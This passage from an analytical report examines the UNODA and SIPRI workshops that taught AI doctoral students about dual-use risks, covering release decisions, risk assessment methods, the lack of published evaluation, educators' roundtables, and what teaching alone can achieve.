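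| Design | Put an inaudible watermark in the output | Engineering time and perhaps some sound quality |
| Publication | Publish the method and results but withhold the training code | Other groups can't easily check or extend the work |
| Release | Run the model as an online service instead of offering a download | Running costs and responsibility for patients' voice data |
| Choice of users | Give access only through speech clinics | Slower uptake and no access for patients without a suitable clinic |
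| Transfer | Warn social media companies and election authorities what the model can do | Staff time, possibly with no response |

The release decision matters most. Someone with a copy of the model can probably disable the consent check and the watermark, so those measures depend on keeping the model on the group's own servers. Releasing the model would also be the hardest decision to reverse, because the group can't recall a download, but it can open up access later if it waits. A sensible choice would be to publish the paper, run the service for clinics and keep the model private. This would certainly have some disadvantages for patients and other researchers, and how much it reduced misuse would depend on whether propagandists could find an equally good tool elsewhere.

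### Tools whose uses nobody can foresee

The method is fairly easy to apply to the voice generator because the misuse is so close to the purpose. The same is true of the toxicity model that researchers adapted in 2022 to design poisons. The method is harder to apply to a general-purpose language model, or to a software library for training neural networks, which thousands of people might use for things its makers never considered.

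The slides describe responsible innovation as focusing on specific applications. A general-purpose tool such as a language model has no fixed set of applications, so a student could not list every possible misuse of it. The slides also mention that general-purpose AI is difficult for regulators, but the three steps include no separate procedure for it.

One way round this is to start from the harm, using a fault tree. The makers can pick a few severe outcomes, such as an attack on a power grid, and ask whether their tool would make any of the steps towards them much easier. They can then test for particular capabilities without predicting who will use the tool or why. Large AI companies do something like this when they test whether their models could help with cyberattacks or weapons. However, the makers won't test for harms they didn't list.

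A model's technical properties also give some indication of risk before anyone knows how it will be used. Boulanin and colleagues point out that the computing resources needed to retrain or repurpose a model vary with its training data and with whether it is generative. The slides present responsible innovation as a process that continues through deployment, so makers can repeat the assessment as they learn more. This works much better for an online service, where the provider can watch for misuse and change the safeguards, than for a model that people have already downloaded.

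Most of these measures would achieve very little for the software library. Restricting access would burden thousands of legitimate users, and anyone with bad intentions could use a different library. The reasonable decision would usually be to accept the risk, a response the slides call unlikely.

In their November 2025 report, the handbook's three authors recommended that major companies support better methods of evaluating risk in large language models and make it safer for outsiders to evaluate them independently. They also advised smaller developers of specialised systems to ask third parties for help assessing risk. A student working alone on a general tool could likewise ask a supervisor, an ethics board or a security specialist, provided that one of them knows enough about both AI and international security.

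## What effect the workshops had: surveys, accounts and outside studies

There is very little public evidence of how the workshops affected the students. UNODA and SIPRI planned to survey people before and after the activities, but they do not appear to have published any results. UNODA's event reports contain none, and its list of project resources includes no evaluation. The organisers may have included the results in their quarterly reports to the Council of the European Union, or they may never have run the surveys.

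The organisers did publish figures from a poll of experts. Boulanin and colleagues report that about 15 people from government, universities, civil society and industry rated their concern about several misuses of AI from 0 to 5. Fourteen of the 15 who answered the question on political uses, such as surveillance and deception, chose 5, compared with one of the 14 who answered the question on physical attacks. The poll was not about the teaching, but the organisers' willingness to publish numbers from such a small group makes the lack of figures for students a little more surprising.

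A before-and-after survey would have taken little effort and given a fairly good measure of short-term learning. The organisers could have asked the 18 students in Tallinn, on the first morning and again on the last afternoon, to describe one way somebody could misuse their research and one thing they could do about it. If five had answered well the first time and 15 the second, the workshop would be the obvious explanation even without a comparison group, because few people would learn this in two days otherwise. The results would mean less if students only rated their own knowledge, since people tend to give favourable answers to hosts who have paid for their travel.

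The type of question also matters. *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* (2026), a study of how technology students understand AI risks, uses both direct questions and scenarios. A student may agree that misuse is a serious problem when asked directly, but fail to notice the risk of it in the description of an ordinary research project. Noticing it there is much closer to what the workshops were meant to teach.

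The organisers would have to contact the students again to learn whether they later did research differently. The Malmö group took the course in November 2023, so many of them will have finished their degrees by the end of 2026. UNODA and SIPRI could ask the students whether they have ever withheld code, consulted an ethics board or changed a design because of possible misuse. Any rejected applicants would make a useful comparison, though an imperfect one because the organisers selected partly on motivation.

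### What participants wrote

Masahiro Negishi, who took part in the Malmö workshop, posted a short note, *Attended an educational workshop on Responsible AI for Peace and Security*, on his website. He lists four topics he learned about: how the development and spread of AI can create risks for peace and security, how to reduce those risks, what responsible innovation is, and possible risk scenarios. He planned to write a longer post.

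The list is close to the organisers' first two learning aims, so the organisers evidently covered that material. It leaves out their third aim, promoting responsible AI to other people. Negishi also pairs development with diffusion, as the December 2025 slides do, which suggests that the organisers were already teaching this distinction at the first workshop. His note is better evidence of what the course taught than of its effect, because he doesn't mention what he knew beforehand or what he would now do differently.

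More notes of this kind would not show what participants in general thought of the workshops. Students who write about a workshop on their own websites probably enjoyed it or want it on their record, while a student who found it obvious or irrelevant has little reason to post anything. Even if ten of the 60 documented participants posted enthusiastic accounts, the views of the other 50 would still be unknown.

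Boulanin and colleagues report that many of the doctoral students at the workshops found it took a good deal of imagination to see how their research could lead to harm. Most university AI laboratories do fundamental research, and much of what they produce is theory that nobody could misuse without a lot of further work. The students' difficulty supports the organisers' choice of scenario exercises, but it also suggests that the skill is hard to apply afterwards, since a student who can foresee harm with a facilitator and a prepared scenario may not be able to do so alone with unfinished research.

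### The educators' roundtables and the New York workshop

One objection to the workshops is that they reached very few students, most of whom were probably interested already. The organisers reply that they were building a model for other teachers, as the European External Action Service had planned. This answer is fair but partial, because an exercise that works with 18 volunteers may not work with 200 students in a compulsory course.

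UNODA and SIPRI held four roundtables with professors and other staff from science and engineering faculties, and two of them have public descriptions. On 5 June 2024, the day before the Lisbon workshop, they met AI experts, curriculum developers and governance specialists at Instituto Superior Técnico to discuss how to fit peace and security into the training of AI students. The meeting followed the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. UNODA's report could therefore have summarised the ideas, but it gives only the topics.

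The Brussels roundtable took place on 19 November 2024, again the day before the student workshop. FARI says the roundtable was meant to discuss existing good practices, consider how to spread them and identify gaps, but reports no outcomes. The timing would have let educators at both meetings stay to watch the student exercises, but neither account mentions anyone doing so.

The two-day workshop in New York on 8–9 May 2025 gave educators more time. UNODA and SIPRI ran it with New York University (NYU), at the university's engineering school and at UN headquarters. On the first day, participants compared teaching practices and discussed how to bring dual-use risks into technical courses. On the second, they met senior officials, including Amandeep Gill, the UN Secretary-General's envoy for digital and emerging technologies. João Fonseca gave a talk at that week's events on how large language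 models work and why they hallucinate (produce false statements), which he designed for a wide audience, including people from outside AI.

This was very probably the international workshop in the EU's plan, although neither UNODA nor SIPRI calls it that. Its content matches the plan, except that the published accounts do not mention a planned discussion of how to support students in responsible AI once they have jobs. The number of workshops also fits. Boulanin and colleagues mention five in-person workshops for graduate students between 2022 and 2025, which would be the four in Europe and this one.

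NYU's Tandon School of Engineering published two reactions to the event, both from people who helped organise it. Charles Ovink of UNODA was encouraged by the participants' readiness to engage with each other. Ludovic Righetti, a roboticist at the school and a member of the project's advisory board, said he had learned a lot. A comment from a visiting lecturer who planned to use the exercises would have been more informative.

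UNODA and SIPRI have continued to promote the idea, including to an audience of more than 200 at the AI for Good summit in Geneva in July 2025. But no university appears to have announced a course that uses the project's material. This may be partly because the handbook came out only that July and new teaching often takes a year or more to arrange. Lecturers can also use an exercise from the material without announcing it.

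Boulanin and colleagues name NYU, Delft University of Technology, Umeå University and Tallinn University of Technology as exceptions that have made some effort to bring ethics and responsible innovation into mainstream teaching. Three of the four helped to host the project's workshops, but Boulanin and colleagues do not credit the project with these efforts, and some of the work predates it. Virginia Dignum, a professor at Umeå who spoke in New York, published a book on responsible AI in 2019, four years before the project began. Universities with an interest in the subject were natural hosts, so at least some of the influence probably ran from them to the project.

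### What the organisers concluded

By November 2025, the organisers had partly changed their diagnosis of the problem. Boulanin and colleagues still found students' understanding superficial, but they also reported that academics widely accept that researchers should consider their work's effects on society. In their view, the main disagreement is over how far such concerns should influence what researchers publish. If they are right, a survey of awareness would not measure the harder part of the problem, which is what people do once they are aware.

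Incentives explain much of that difficulty. In one example, a researcher writes a new algorithm for controlling a swarm of drones. If the researcher posts the code on GitHub, a public software site, armed forces and criminals can download it as easily as colleagues can. Large universities often have a review board that can advise on such cases, but researchers usually have to approach it themselves, and it is reportedly not uncommon for junior researchers to skip this step even when the rules require it. Academic promotion depends heavily on publications and gives no credit for time spent reducing misuse. A doctoral student who decides after a workshop to hold back code may therefore hurt their own career.

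They therefore recommend that professors discuss misuse in technical classes, together with technical ways of preventing it, and they suggest the handbook as a source of exercises. They also say that senior academics should set an example in their own publications, that universities could make responsible practice a criterion for promotion, and that governments could encourage universities to make responsible innovation an important part of AI courses. Lecturers' freedom to add this material varies, since some governments set the curriculum centrally and many courses are already full.

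These proposals are sensible, but the report includes no trial of any of them. It does not recommend a separate two-day workshop for volunteers, which is consistent with the idea that the workshops were a way to develop material and that the lasting work would have to happen in ordinary courses.

### How much a researcher can control

Even a well-taught researcher has limited control over how other people use published work. In *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?*, Righetti and Boulanin (2026) give the example of Betaflight, open-source flight-control software for drones. Ukrainian manufacturers now use it in kamikaze drones, which explode on impact. They acknowledge that military use is not necessarily misuse, and many people would think this use justified. But Betaflight's developers could not have stopped a less sympathetic army from using it the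 same way.

Researchers have more influence before they release their work than after. They can leave out dangerous details, as the scientists who adapted the toxicity model did by publishing only the general logic of their experiment. They can also release a less capable version, release the work in stages while watching for misuse, or restrict access to people they have checked. Documentation also matters, because tested and well-explained software takes far less effort to misuse than a theoretical paper.

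It is hard to know early enough what to restrict. In *Creative Uses of IT*, a chapter on governing dual-use technology, Riebe, Schmid and Reuter explain that dual-use potential is hard to assess in basic research and harder to prevent in applied research. The best time to restrict a technology is probably just before release, when its likely uses are fairly clear and nobody else has a copy.

Academics often make that decision themselves, but employees usually don't. Boulanin and colleagues report that many people who worked on safety and risk evaluation at OpenAI left after the launch of ChatGPT because they disagreed with the company over how careful it was being. They knew far more about the risks than a two-day course could teach, but that apparently wasn't enough to change the company's approach.

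### What students elsewhere know

Research on students outside the project is mixed on the problem the workshops were trying to solve. Riebe and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Haunschild and others as evidence that students are aware of ethical and dual-use risks from AI, but *Rethinking AI Literacy Education in Higher Education* describes awareness of AI risks as uneven and technology students' understanding of them as relatively little studied.

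The two descriptions are compatible. A student can know that AI helps people make weapons or propaganda without seeing any connection to a thesis on, say, compressing neural networks. If this is common, the workshops would mainly help students practise making that connection. On a survey that asked only about general awareness, students would already score high on the first morning and have little room to improve.

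Awareness also depends on where people study. The Technical University of Darmstadt has a "civil clause" that commits its research and teaching to peaceful purposes. Since 1986, its computer science student council has used a baby holding an assault rifle as its mascot to remind the faculty that innovation can serve good and bad ends. Students there have probably met the idea of dual use long before attending a UN workshop. The same two-day workshop might teach much more to students whose universities never mention it.

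Neither study evaluates a course, so they can help to explain who might benefit from the workshops but not how much anyone did.

### What teaching can do alone

In their paper on open robotics, Righetti and Boulanin propose four kinds of action: teaching responsible robotics, rewarding risk assessment, limiting the spread of high-risk material, and agreeing on red lines, meaning uses that the field would treat as unacceptable. They call education "a requisite" for the rest. They are not neutral, because Boulanin helped to lead the project, Righetti advised it, and the same EU funding partly paid for the paper. Even so, their proposals imply that education alone would fall well short.

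Risk assessment is the measure that depends most on teaching. The paper suggests that funders could require it and that journals could treat it as a contribution worth publishing. It includes a grid in which researchers score likelihood and severity from 1 to 3 and multiply the two. A project that scores 1 may need no precautions, while one that scores 9 calls for drastic ones. The workshop slides lack such a threshold. The paper also recommends that researchers weigh the benefits of openness.

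The scores are still judgements, and a researcher who cannot imagine any misuse will score everything as 1. Reviewers need the same training to notice possible misuse. Riebe and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which only 11 per cent of senior editors at engineering and technology journals had come across dual-use questions in submitted papers. Some of the others may have received such papers without recognising the problem.

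Limits on access depend much less on what the average researcher knows. Righetti and Boulanin suggest that some software repositories could ask users to prove their identity and say what they want the code for, as companies that make synthetic genes already do with customers. This check works on people who have never taken an ethics course, although somebody with training has to decide which code needs it. Licences that forbid certain uses could set red lines, but agreeing on those lines would be slow. Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 and remain divided over what to prohibit.

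The life sciences, which Ovink held up as an example for AI, already combine several of these measures. Governments regulate some biological research closely, and the main preprint servers for biology and medicine, where scientists post papers before peer review, screen submissions for biosecurity or health risks. Biologists therefore encounter the subject repeatedly at work, while AI and robotics researchers face fewer such checks, so the same teaching might achieve less in AI and robotics.

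Some of the paper's suggestions need no new rules. A doctoral supervisor can ask about misuse whenever a student presents a project, or invite a security specialist to a seminar. A student back from Tallinn or Lisbon would then have regular occasions to use the training, instead of having to raise the subject alone, perhaps a week before a conference deadline.
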